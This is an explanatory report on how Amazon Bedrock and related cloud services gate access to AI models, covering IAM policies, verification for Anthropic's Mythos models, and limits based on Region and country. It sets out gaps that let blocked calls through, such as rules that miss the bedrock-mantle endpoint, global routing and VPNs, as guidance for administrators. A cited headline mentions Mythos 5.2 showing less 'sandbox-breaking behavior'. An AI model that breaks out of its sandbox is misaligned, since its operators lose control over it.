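# Restricting access to AI models through cloud platforms: Amazon Bedrock and the limits of control at inference

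## How a cloud platform serves a model, and who can cut access

Amazon Bedrock is a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, that lets companies and public bodies use AI models without running the models themselves. A customer's program sends text to AWS, whose computers run the model and return an answer, and AWS bills the customer. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. The developer is the company that trained the model, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI. The host is the company that runs the model and answers requests. The host needs a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone else with a copy and the right hardware could run the model too.

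As long as the weights stay with the developer and the host, those two companies can refuse customers, and governments can tell them to. In June 2026, AWS (2026) offered Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of customers who already had an earlier preview. Within days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, the US government put export controls on Mythos 5 and its generally available counterpart, Claude Fable 5, which shut out customers outside the United States. Which company can refuse a request, and on what grounds, depends on who runs the model and what that company learns about the customer.

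### The path of a request

Each request needs credentials, and Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, in its version of 25 November 2026, describes three kinds. Anthropic recommends a service role, an AWS identity that an administrator sets up and that Bedrock takes on when the program calls. Alternatively, an employee signs in through the company's identity system and receives temporary AWS credentials, valid for at most 12 hours, which are used to sign each request. The least preferred option is a bearer token, a string that works for whoever holds it. In each case, the employer knows which person is typing, but AWS needs to recognise only an account and a role within it.

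The program sends the request to an endpoint, the network address where a service receives requests for a model. Bedrock has two endpoints, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, and the address of each includes the name of a Region, a geographic group of AWS data centres. Both use the same inference engine, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* in August 2026, but they differ in features and available models. In late November, Anthropic listed its two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as available only on bedrock-runtime.

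The customer, AWS and the model's developer can each set conditions that must be met before the model runs. The customer's administrator writes a policy in AWS's permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), which can limit a role to certain models. AWS sets admission criteria for each Claude model, so that some are open to every Bedrock customer and others require verification. A developer can also add a condition for AWS to enforce. According to AWS's *Data retention*, as of 23 November 2026 a request to the Fable models returned an error unless AWS had permission to keep and review the customer's prompts and outputs.

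The model sits in what AWS calls a Model Deployment Account. AWS's *Data protection*, in its June 2026 version, describes one such account per developer in each Region, which the Bedrock team owns and operates. After the developer delivers the model, AWS copies the developer's software into the account, and the developer then has no access to the account, its logs or customers' prompts. Anthropic therefore has to get AWS to act if it wants a model taken down from Bedrock. AWS has also designed the engine so that its own staff cannot read customer data, which it calls zero operator access, though it makes exceptions for abuse checks on certain models.

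Filters check the text going into and coming out of the model. Customers can configure one set, called Guardrails, which in August 2026 worked on bedrock-runtime but not on bedrock-mantle. AWS also runs its own classifiers, which are smaller models that label harmful content, and it may block an image that appears to show child sexual abuse. Model developers add their own classifiers too. For example, AWS described Mythos 5 at launch as the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers.

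Bedrock then returns the answer to the program and records the call in CloudWatch and CloudTrail, AWS's monitoring and audit services. Anthropic advises customers to keep these activity logs for at least 30 days. A customer can still lose access after many successful requests. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of 4 November 2026, AWS may email the account holder questions when its checks find a possible violation, and may suspend access to a model or to all of Bedrock if the customer does not answer or comply.

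### Four ways to serve a model

Bedrock is one of several routes to a frontier model, and who can cut access depends on the route. A company that buys directly from a developer deals with only one party. With the Claude API, for instance, Anthropic opens the account, runs the model, sends the bill and can close the account.

Claude Platform on AWS resembles Bedrock for the buyer, who signs in with AWS credentials and pays through AWS, but Anthropic operates the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* (version of 13 November 2026), an AWS gateway checks the caller's permissions, obtains a signed identity token and forwards it to Anthropic. At sign-up the customer also gives Anthropic its organisation name, type of entity, country and intended use, and accepts Anthropic's terms. Either company could therefore cut off a customer, AWS by refusing the sign-in and Anthropic by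 refusing to run the model.

In May 2026, an AWS guide described AWS and Anthropic as independent data processors under this arrangement. By November, Anthropic described itself as the processor of prompts and outputs, and AWS as the processor of billing and identity data. Anthropic also said that month that workspaces created since 18 September run on AWS infrastructure, but that it might process requests from older workspaces elsewhere. Even in the newer workspaces, Anthropic runs the model on AWS's machines, so a customer who wants only AWS to handle its prompts still has to use Bedrock.

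A customer can run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, by renting a plain server and installing the weights itself. According to AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* (August 2026), AWS has no mechanism for its staff or systems to read the memory of such a server. AWS knows who rents the machine and can end the rental, but the customer keeps the weights and can move them to another provider. Bedrock also serves open-weight models. In February 2026 AWS added a group of them in its Sydney Region, from developers including DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI (*Amazon Bedrock adds support for the latest open-weight models*). A customer refused one of these models on Bedrock loses little beyond the convenience of having AWS host it.

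| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the prompts | Who identifies the customer | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service (Claude API) | Anthropic | Anthropic, within its retention policy | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Developer's service sold through a cloud (Claude Platform on AWS) | Anthropic | Anthropic, within its retention policy | AWS at sign-in; Anthropic through its sign-up form | Anthropic; AWS can block sign-in |
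| Model run by the host (Claude in Amazon Bedrock) | AWS has a working copy; Anthropic keeps the original | AWS, for models that require review; not Anthropic | AWS, plus a verification step for some models | AWS; Anthropic only through AWS |
| Open-weight model run by the customer on a rented server | The customer, and anyone else who downloads them | The customer | AWS, only as the renter of a server | The customer; AWS can end the rental but cannot recall the weights |

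In all four cases an organisation can also restrict its own people's access. AWS extended this control in December 2026 with Bedrock Gateway, which lets administrators decide which models users and groups may call, according to ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*.

On 2 December 2026, in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership*, Amazon announced that customers can run Claude inside their own data centres on equipment it calls AWS AI Factories. This newer option does not fit neatly into any row of the table. A working copy of the weights must sit in the customer's building, and who could switch it off would depend on who operates the equipment and whether it needs a connection to AWS to keep working.

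### What a restriction can limit

A restriction on a model can limit who uses it, from where, for what purpose, or for how long. The host has different information about each of these.

Limits on who can use a model are the closest fit to what a cloud platform already does, because every request carries an account's credentials. At AWS's re:Invent conference in late 2026, for example, OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock to eligible AWS customers through a programme called Daybreak Red. AWS can check that a request came from an approved bank's account, but it has to trust the bank about which employee, contractor or outside program sent it.

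The location of a request can mean the country where the customer has its legal seat, the place from which a user connects, or the location of the servers. A Region setting controls the location of the servers, and a company abroad may well call a Region in Virginia. The June 2026 export controls concerned the customers, so AWS could not have determined from the endpoint's Region alone whether a request complied.

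Purpose is harder for a host to check, since the same prompt can serve both permitted and forbidden uses. AWS warned public-sector customers in mid-2026 that some developers prohibit using their models for surveillance, facial recognition, predictive policing or automated profiling. Some of these bans are absolute, while others let customers apply to the developer for an exception. Such rules mostly depend on what customers declare about their use, backed by contract and the threat of suspension. Classifiers only block certain kinds of text, such as instructions for attacking a computer system, whatever the reason for the request.

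A time limit can apply to a permission, an exemption or the model itself. The 12-hour credentials described above are a weak limit, because an authorised customer can get new ones. AWS set a firmer limit for some large customers it had exempted from having their Fable 5 traffic stored. As of early November 2026, that exemption was due to end on 31 December. The most drastic limit is withdrawal of the model, which ends access for customers already using it and may come without notice.

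Actual restrictions often combine limits on who can use a model with limits on what they can ask it to do. In a single product decision, AWS and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to fewer customers than Fable 5 and blocked fewer kinds of request on it. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) described the later 5.2 versions in the same way, as one underlying model under two sets of access terms.

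### Bedrock as a likely test surface

Bedrock is a likely test surface for access restrictions. Developers, governments and AWS will probably try new restrictions there on real customers, and outsiders will probably be able to see whether they work from public pages or their own accounts. This is an inference from how the service operates, and neither AWS nor any developer is known to have described Bedrock as a test. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* presents it as a secure place to run models, with protection for their weights.

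The inference needs four premises, and each could fail without the others.

Model developers on Bedrock share one account system. AWS's *Endpoint availability by models* listed 18 of them in July 2026, including Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI. Once AWS has built a restriction for one developer, it can offer it to the others, and outsiders can compare how each uses it. The data-retention setting works this way, with one scale of modes for all models and a minimum for each model. The premise would gain support if a second developer adopted a restriction that AWS had first built for another. Access checks that developers run themselves count against it, and some already exist. Customers reach Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programs, and OpenAI admits users to its cyber models through Daybreak. So for the most tightly restricted models, an important part of the access decision may happen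 outside Bedrock.

AWS also sets access criteria for each model. In late November 2026, Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 as open and Mythos 5.1 as requiring verification. An account holder who can call Fable 5.1 but is refused Mythos 5.1 has a small controlled comparison, since the account, network and host are the same. Consistent refusals of this kind would be evidence that AWS enforces the criteria for each model. If an unverified account got an answer from Mythos 5.1, that would show the verification requirement was not enforced. If AWS routinely suspended whole accounts, the distinction between models would matter less.

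Public documentation shows changes in the conditions for using a model. The 3 June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described fully automated checks, with no human review and no storage of prompts. Six days later, when Fable 5 came out, AWS required the model's users to opt in to sharing their data with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) could report that there was no alternative, because the model's published settings listed only one permitted mode. By November AWS had replaced this requirement with review by its own staff and labelled the old mode legacy.

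That sequence is the best evidence so far that companies try out restrictions on Bedrock, although they also revise product terms for commercial reasons. Account holders can also query a model directly. On bedrock-mantle, a model that the account's data setting rules out appears as "unavailable" with the reason attached. In a thread on AWS's question forum, *Amazon Bedrock*, another user showed a customer how to look this up. A published rule that differed from what accounts experienced, or rules that moved out of public view, would be evidence against the premise. Anthropic's November list already refers readers to the AWS console for the criteria of several newer models, including Opus 5.5.

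The documentation describes the rule but provides much less evidence of whether it works in practice. An outsider can confirm that AWS refuses an unapproved account but cannot count the unapproved people who get through on an approved one. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs a customer's AI agents and the security controls, customers still need ways to test that the controls work.

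The remaining premise is that large regulated customers should object early to badly designed restrictions. Anthropic directs organisations that need US government security authorisations or must meet American health-privacy rules to Bedrock, and OpenAI names the bank JPMorgan Chase as a user of its cyber models there. Britain's Ministry of Justice publishes guidance for staff who use Bedrock, and tells them to contact a support team if they need a model that its catalogue does not list. Organisations like these employ people to read access conditions and object to them. It would support the premise if such a customer publicly refused a condition and AWS then changed it, but outsiders learn little if the objections and exceptions stay in private contracts. These customers also reveal little about how well a restriction resists evasion, because a bank with a compliance department has little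 reason to borrow someone else's account.

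## How Bedrock decides which customers may call a model

A new customer with an ordinary AWS account and a valid payment method can call almost any model on Bedrock within minutes. AWS restricts a few models, including Anthropic's Mythos series, to accounts that have gone through an approval process.

### Automatic access since October 2025

Before October 2025, someone in each account had to enable every model by hand on the console's Model Access page. On 15 October, AWS ended that step in all its commercial Regions for serverless models, which it runs on its own pool of machines and bills by use (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025). AWS also retired the Model Access page and the permission that went with it, so customer rules that relied on that permission stopped working (AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*).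 Blocks that customers had set through ordinary IAM policies stayed in place.

This reversed the default. A company that did nothing used to have no access to a new model. Now any employee with general Bedrock permissions can use the model unless an administrator has blocked it. A customer also accepts the developer's licence automatically by making the first call. AWS advises companies that want to read the licence first to block the model, read the terms and then lift the block (*Request access to models*, version of 28 July 2026).

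Anthropic is the only developer whose models require an extra step. Before an account first uses a Claude model, the customer fills in a form with its company name, website, industry and a description of the intended use of up to 8,192 characters. The customer also states whether the users will be its own staff, outsiders or both. Students and independent developers without a company site can give a GitHub profile or a personal portfolio. One form covers the account, or every account in an AWS organisation if the company submits it from the organisation's management account.

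AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, so nobody has time to read the answers first. AWS's technical reference for the form, *PutUseCaseForModelAccess*, lists four errors (missing permissions, invalid entries, too many requests and a fault at AWS), none of which covers an unsuitable purpose. The form therefore provides a written statement that AWS or Anthropic could compare with the account's later behaviour, but it keeps out only people who are unwilling to fill it in.

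AWS GovCloud (US), a separate set of Regions for US government work, kept the older procedure. As of July 2026, customers there still enabled models on the Model Access page, and they also had to enable third-party models in a linked commercial account. AWS told them it would grant or deny access to Claude based on their answers on the form, so the same form can work as a real check where AWS evaluates the answers.

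AWS says the form does not apply to Claude models on the bedrock-mantle endpoint, but gives no reason. This exemption became more important in June 2026, when AWS redesigned the Bedrock console around that endpoint (*Amazon Bedrock launches a redesigned console optimized for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs*, 2026). A new customer who follows the console's suggested path may never see the form. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, runs only on bedrock-runtime, so its users would have to complete the form if the July rule still holds.

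Documentation can lag behind these changes. In late November 2026, more than a year after AWS retired the Model Access page for commercial customers, Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* still told readers to request access there.

### Subscribing through AWS Marketplace

Many third-party models also require a subscription through AWS Marketplace, where AWS sells other companies' software. The first call to such a model starts the subscription in the background. To complete it, the caller's role needs three Marketplace permissions and the account needs a valid payment method. AWS allows up to 15 minutes for this, and calls may succeed in the meantime. If either is missing, the subscription fails and later calls return an access-denied error. Once the subscription is complete, everyone in the account with permission to call models can use the model without Marketplace permissions.

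AWS warns that administrators cannot reliably block a model by blocking its subscription. A rule against subscribing does not stop the first call, because Bedrock starts the subscription itself. Deleting an existing subscription does not block the model either, because the next call creates a new one. A subscription in one Region also makes the model available in every other Region that offers it.

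Some models have no Marketplace listing to block. In July 2026, AWS's list of developers without one included OpenAI. By 19 October, according to AWS's *Use product ID condition keys to control access*, the list included Google, NVIDIA, xAI and several Chinese developers and, from OpenAI, only its open-weight models. A rule that relies on Marketplace could therefore become outdated whenever AWS changes how it sells a model. AWS advises denying the call to the model itself.

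### Allow-lists and verification for Mythos

AWS handled Claude Mythos Preview very differently, giving access to an initial allow-list of organisations that its account teams contacted, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). The announcement included no way to apply. Anthropic's model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and showing how to exploit them. AWS began offering it on 7 April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for getting the model to defenders first. AWS and Anthropic gave priority to companies that the internet depends on and to maintainers of open-source software. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the programme's supporters, according to a Reuters report cited in VPN Central's *AWS and Anthropic push AI-powered cybersecurity forward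 with Project Glasswing*.

The preview ran only in the Northern Virginia Region and only on bedrock-mantle. However, AWS's public reference page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, included the model's ID and sample code for calling it, so anyone with an AWS account could have sent a correctly written request. AWS therefore had to enforce the allow-list by checking the account behind each request, and hiding the model would have added little protection.

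Mythos 5 followed in June for the same customers, in the same Region and on the same endpoint. As of 11 November, AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* still described access as limited because the model's cybersecurity and biology skills can be used for both defence and attack. Mythos 5 also has a Marketplace product ID, like many models that are open to everyone. The Marketplace and allow-list conditions are therefore separate, and an account needs to meet both.

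AWS kept access to Mythos 5.1 limited in September, according to AWS (2026). By November, organisations applied for access instead of being invited, using two Anthropic schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it said it had recently expanded both schemes (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). AWS kept the verification condition for Mythos 5.2 on Bedrock, according to Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

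Mythos 5.2 is also no longer limited to a single Region, as its predecessors were. Approved customers call it on bedrock-runtime, and AWS can send their requests to Regions across the United States or worldwide. AWS and Anthropic now seem to rely more on checking the customer than on keeping the model in one place.

Applicants to the cyber programme give details of their organisation and of the person applying, which Anthropic uses to verify them. They also describe their security work and attest to having certain security controls. Anthropic sets different controls for different tiers of access, and independent researchers can apply only for the tier it calls Defense. On Bedrock, Anthropic also requires customers to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps prompts and outputs in storage the customer controls. This arrangement was not yet generally available when Anthropic published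 the requirement.

Anthropic's approval lifts its blocks on work that could help either attackers or defenders. Each approval covers one organisation ID, AWS account ID or Azure tenant ID, according to an approval email from Anthropic published by Fintable (2026). If the customer signs in to a different organisation, including one it has just created, the blocks return. Approved customers still may not develop ransomware, build systems for controlling hacked computers or extract data on a large scale.

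Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* described the new Mythos as limited to verified organisations. However, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code for flaws, even if they are outside the cyber programme. This exception makes sense if Anthropic is mainly worried about open-ended use, since a product with a fixed task gives customers less freedom than direct access to the model. It also means that a company refused access on Bedrock might still use the model through Claude Security.

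OpenAI's models on Bedrock also range from open to approval-only. Any Bedrock customer can use OpenAI's four open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b, without a Marketplace subscription. In early November, AWS announced that GPT-6.1 Terra had come to Bedrock. Only customers in the Daybreak Red programme can use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI and Anthropic each give their restricted model a separate name, so a customer's administrators can write a rule that applies only to that model.

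### Permissions that the customer sets

Once AWS has admitted an account, the customer's administrators decide who in it can call which model, mainly through IAM policies. These policies list the actions a person or program may take and on which resources. A company with many AWS accounts can add service control policies (SCPs), which apply to the whole organisation or to a branch of it.

Each role starts with no permissions, so an IAM policy has to allow an action before anyone can take it. An SCP limits what the accounts under it can do but grants no permissions. An explicit deny in either kind of policy overrides any allow. Suppose head office uses an SCP to deny all DeepSeek models, which is one of AWS's own examples. An administrator in a subsidiary could still write a policy allowing her team to use everything on Bedrock, but AWS would refuse the team's calls to DeepSeek. SCPs do not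 apply to the organisation's management account, so people who work in that account need separate rules.

A list of denied models gets out of date quickly, because AWS keeps adding models and new ones are open by default. Administrators can instead deny every model except those on an approved list, using an element of AWS's policy language called NotResource. In AWS's example, one statement allows every Bedrock action on every resource, and a second denies InvokeModel and its streaming version on every resource except Amazon's Nova models and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

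The table shows how AWS would apply this policy to three requests on bedrock-runtime, according to its published rules.

| Request | Does the allow statement match? | Does the deny statement match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Nova model, called by its own ID | Yes | No, Nova is on the approved list | AWS runs the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes | AWS refuses |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, called through an inference profile | Yes | Yes, the profile is not on the approved list | AWS refuses |

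The third result is surprising because the policy is meant to permit Sonnet 4.5. AWS offers newer Claude models only through inference profiles, which combine a model with the Regions where it may run. If a customer calls Sonnet 4.5 by its plain ID, Bedrock returns an error with an instruction to use a profile. The profile has its own identifier, which the example policy leaves out, so the deny statement blocks it like any other unapproved resource.

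To restrict access to one model, an administrator should name both the model and its inference profile, according to AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* (October 2026). The sample policies in *How do I resolve "Access denied" errors*, a help page on AWS's re:Post question forum, also list both.

An administrator could even add all inference profiles to the approved list without giving access to other models. A separate post on AWS re:Post explains that a call through a profile also invokes the underlying model, so a rule against that model still blocks the call. A call to Claude Opus 4.6, for example, would pass the check on its profile but fail the check on the model.

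Denying InvokeModel also blocks Converse, another way to send a request, because Converse depends on InvokeModel. AWS's October example also denies a separate action that starts batch jobs, in which Bedrock processes a file of prompts. The policy with the approved list omits that action, and a careful administrator would add it.

### Why bedrock-mantle needs separate rules

The policy above has a larger gap in that neither of its statements applies to the bedrock-mantle endpoint. Both statements use actions with the prefix `bedrock`, while requests to that endpoint use the prefix `bedrock-mantle`, which AWS treats as a separate service. The action that runs a model there is `CreateInference`, according to AWS's *Making inference requests* (June 2026).

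The outcome then depends on the role's other permissions. If the role has none, AWS refuses the request because nothing allows it. If the role has AmazonBedrockMantleInferenceAccess, a policy AWS created in December 2025, it can run any model the account can reach, including those the administrator meant to block. An organisation-wide SCP that denies `bedrock:*` does not block these requests either.

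Customers who wrote their rules during the October 2025 changeover should check them, since those rules probably do not mention bedrock-mantle.

Fixing a rule takes more than changing its prefix. On bedrock-runtime, a policy identifies the model as a resource. According to AWS's July 2026 reference, the resource on bedrock-mantle is a project, which is a container in the customer's account, and the policy identifies the model through a condition called `bedrock-mantle:Model`. A working rule would deny CreateInference on all projects unless the model named in the request is on the approved list.

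In the November version of its guide to this endpoint, Anthropic recommended allowing CreateInference only on the identifiers of the approved models. That resembles the rules for bedrock-runtime but differs from AWS's July reference. AWS may have changed its rules since July, or the guide may be wrong. An administrator can test the policy by calling a model that it should block.

The same problem affects bearer tokens. Each endpoint has its own permission for using them, and in August 2026 AWS advised customers who want to stop all token access to deny both. But Anthropic's guide to bedrock-mantle tells administrators to block long-term tokens through the permission with the `bedrock` prefix. If AWS's account is right, an administrator who follows only that instruction leaves long-term tokens usable on bedrock-mantle.

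Default logs can miss calls made through bedrock-mantle. CloudTrail records calls to models on bedrock-runtime at no extra charge. On bedrock-mantle it treats them as data events, which customers have to turn on and pay for, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* (June 2026). Even then, a search for only the older service name will not find them. A company's usual reports could therefore miss an employee using a blocked model through bedrock-mantle.

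A bank whose account is approved for Mythos, for example, might want only its security team to use the models. Mythos 5 runs only on bedrock-mantle and Mythos 5.2 only on bedrock-runtime, so the bank needs a rule for each endpoint.

### Customer rules and platform rules

Customers use these permissions for their own purposes, such as controlling costs, keeping to licence terms or limiting staff to models that the legal department has reviewed. An administrator who has blocked DeepSeek can unblock it at any time without asking AWS or DeepSeek, so a government that wanted to keep a company from using a model could not rely on the company's own IAM policies.

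Even if an administrator gives every employee permission to call Mythos 5, AWS will refuse the calls if the account has no approval. Bedrock's model availability check partly reflects this separation between the customer's permissions and AWS's approval. It returns separate entries for the licence agreement, authorisation, entitlement and Region. The customer can create the licence agreement, but AWS's July guide does not explain how the authorisation and entitlement entries are set, so an outsider cannot tell from it which of the two an allow-list would change.

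After Anthropic has verified a bank and AWS has opened Mythos to its account, the bank's own policies determine whether five people or five thousand can use the model. Anthropic therefore requires applicants to attest to their security controls, so a setting that the bank could otherwise change freely may be part of a promise to Anthropic. But the approval itself does not alert Anthropic if an administrator later loosens that setting.

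Anthropic controls access more finely on its own service. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that an approval goes to the organisation, and an administrator must then assign it to particular workspaces before anyone can use it. On Bedrock, the approval email ties access to the account ID, and the customer decides whether to narrow it further with the policies described above.

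### What AWS knows about the people behind an account

For most models, AWS knows little about the people using them. It has the account's payment method and, for Claude on bedrock-runtime, the answers on the form. The form has no field for a person's name, an identity document, nationality or country. A customer can state that outsiders will use its product without saying who they are. Because one form can cover a whole organisation, a parent company's description of its business may also be used for subsidiaries that do something quite different.

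AWS's sample log entry for a call on bedrock-mantle shows the account number, the IAM user's name, the internet address the request came from and the software that sent it. If a company's server sends the request, the address is the server's, and the IAM user may be a program that handles requests from thousands of people. The entry does not separately record someone who uses a customer-service chatbot built on Claude.

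Companies that build products on Claude can give AWS more information by labeling a request with the end customer it serves. Anthropic's guide to bedrock-runtime lists this feature, called user profiles, for some models. The company creates the labels, so they are only as accurate as its records, and a company with something to hide could leave them out.

This limited record matters little for models open to everyone, because AWS is not trying to keep any particular person out. It matters much more for restricted models. Through verification, Anthropic gets the applicant's name, a checked organisation and a description of the work. But AWS enforces the result by account number, so requests made with leaked credentials or resold access still come from an approved account.

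With stricter checks on everyone, a student who now gets access in minutes might wait days for someone to review an application, and many students would probably go to another provider or download an open-weight model instead. AWS and the developers have so far used this slower process only for the models they consider most dangerous.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Anthropic also sells Claude through Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, and its verification programme covers all three clouds. An applicant must first link its cloud identity to the application. On Google Cloud, that identity is a project. On Microsoft Foundry, Azure's service for AI models, the customer deploys a Claude model and then links its Azure subscription. However, Anthropic's approval email refers to an Azure tenant, which covers a company's whole Microsoft directory and can contain many subscriptions.

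This difference could affect how many people an approval reaches. Approving one Google Cloud project might give access to a single team, while approving an Azure tenant could give access to an entire company unless its administrators add limits. Approving an AWS account could do either, since some companies run everything in one account and others create one for each team.

Approval on one cloud also does not carry over to another, because Anthropic ties it to a specific identifier. A security firm approved on Google Cloud would need its AWS account approved as well before it could use Mythos on Bedrock. On Bedrock, the firm would also have to meet the requirement for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic's instructions for Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry do not mention.

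## Restricting a model by region, country, ownership and nationality

Suppose a Canadian engineer in Dublin works for a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, and her program calls a Claude model running in Virginia. A rule against "foreign" or "Chinese" use could be based on where the model runs, where the request comes from, where the customer is registered and has its billing address, who owns the customer, or the engineer's own nationality. Whether the rule applies to her depends on which of these it uses. A host such as AWS knows some of these facts far better than others.

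| Fact | What the host can see | How reliable it is | How often the host checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | The Region or routing profile in the request | High, because AWS does the routing | On every request |
| Where the request comes from | The internet address of the calling machine | Low, because a server or VPN hides the user's location | Possible on every request, but it is unclear whether Bedrock does it |
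| Where the customer has its registration and billing address | Account records, tax details and payment method | Moderate, because a foreign subsidiary has a genuine foreign address | When the customer subscribes to a model, and apparently sometimes later |
| Who owns the customer | Company name and website, plus any public registers | Low without an investigation | No published schedule |
| Nationality of the person typing | Nothing, unless the customer supplies it | Only as good as the customer's own checks | Not part of ordinary access to Bedrock |

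### Where the model runs

A customer decides where Bedrock runs a model by choosing how AWS routes the request. For example, a US insurer's program might send an accident report to the Northern Virginia Region to be summarized.

With in-Region routing, AWS runs the model in Virginia and the report never leaves that Region, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*. An administrator can enforce this with an IAM rule that allows calls only to Virginia, then confirm it in CloudTrail. HKU SPACE's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes this setup for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Few Regions offer in-Region routing. In late November 2026, Anthropic listed seven on the bedrock-mantle endpoint, three of them in the United States.

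With a geographic inference profile, AWS chooses among several Regions in one part of the world. The insurer's program still calls Virginia, but gives the ID of the US profile instead of the model's. AWS checks that the program's role may use the profile, and that it may use the model in Virginia and every other Region where the request could go. It then runs the model in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon, depending on traffic and capacity. According to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* (June 2026 version), stored data normally stays in Virginia. However, if AWS keeps the report for abuse checks, it stores it in the Region that ran the model. An organisation-wide rule that blocks only Oregon can break the profile, even for calls made from Virginia.

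With a global profile, AWS can run the model in any of its supported commercial Regions. The log entries stay in Virginia, so the insurer's staff monitor the program as before, even though the model may have processed the report in Tokyo or Frankfurt. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* put the saving at about 10 per cent over a geographic profile in November 2026, so customers who need to keep data in one place pay more.

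Global routing also bypasses some older access rules. When AWS checks permission to run the model anywhere in the world, it sets the requested Region to "unspecified". A rule that denies the Frankfurt Region by name therefore does not match, and Frankfurt may still process the insurer's report. A rule that denies everything outside a list of approved Regions stops the request, because "unspecified" is not on the list. AWS recommends that customers who don't want global routing deny it with a rule that matches "unspecified" and the global profiles.

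### Data residency and who is asking

A data-residency rule requires an organisation to keep or process data in a particular place. Each kind of routing can help a customer meet such a rule, but none limits who sends the request. An employee of a German bank who logs in from Moscow can comply with a rule that data must stay in the European Union, because the bank's program still calls the AWS region in Frankfurt and AWS runs the model in Europe.

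AWS may process a request to Claude Fable 5.1 far from the Region where the customer made it. On 11 November 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, customers could call the model's global profile from 33 commercial Regions, including Cape Town, Bahrain and São Paulo. The US profile also accepted calls from AWS's two Canadian Regions, and AWS could process those requests in Canada or in any of three US Regions. The profile's name therefore does not establish that either the customer or the processing is in the US.

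In June 2026, Mythos 5 ran only in Northern Virginia, and AWS gave it no geographic or global profile. Keeping the model in one Region probably helped protect the weights, since AWS needed working copies only there. But an approved customer's staff in Munich could still send requests to Virginia, so it was the allow-list that restricted who could call the model.

Data residency rules can still shut customers out. In European Regions, bedrock-runtime offered Fable 5.1 only through the global profile, which can process requests outside the EU. A French hospital that had to process its data in the EU therefore could not use the model on that endpoint, although neither AWS nor Anthropic had refused it. It is unclear whether bedrock-mantle gave the hospital another option. Anthropic's late-November guide listed Fable 5.1 on bedrock-mantle, which offers single-Region processing in Ireland and Stockholm,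 but AWS's page from two weeks earlier listed the model there only in a GovCloud Region.

Anthropic's own service has a similar control. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, an administrator can list the places where a workspace's requests may run, and a request that specifies any other place returns an error.

### Where the request comes from

Every call reaches AWS from an internet address, which a host can match to a country using commercial databases. A chatbot's calls come from the company's server, so if an online shop in Ohio runs a chatbot on Claude, AWS sees the same address whether the shopper is in Ohio or Tehran.

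People who call a model directly can hide their location too. Some users in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPN services, which relay their traffic through another country, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. A host can block VPN companies' known addresses, but it cannot easily recognise a private server rented abroad for the same purpose.

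Developers therefore make their customers responsible. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* warns that OpenAI may block or suspend accounts that use its services, or offer access to them, outside the countries it lists. The warning about offering access matters to the Ohio shop because the shop can see its shoppers' addresses and OpenAI cannot.

Cohere, another developer on Bedrock, prohibits use from any "Restricted Location", according to the terms reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* in June 2026. Under the same terms, Cohere does not receive customers' data but does receive usage data, such as volume, from AWS. Cohere would probably need AWS or the customer to tell it about a breach of the location rule.

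### Where the customer is registered and billed

Microsoft openly restricts pay-as-you-go purchases of other companies' models on Azure to customers whose billing account is in a country where the developer has made the offer available. For a preview of Claude Haiku 4.5, the eligible billing countries were those Microsoft calls "Microsoft Managed Countries/Regions", except Belarus and Russia. Microsoft separately listed the Azure regions where customers could deploy the model, East US 2 and Sweden Central. A customer billed in Japan could therefore run the model in Sweden. Microsoft also warns that Anthropic's own policy on supported regions may limit availability further.

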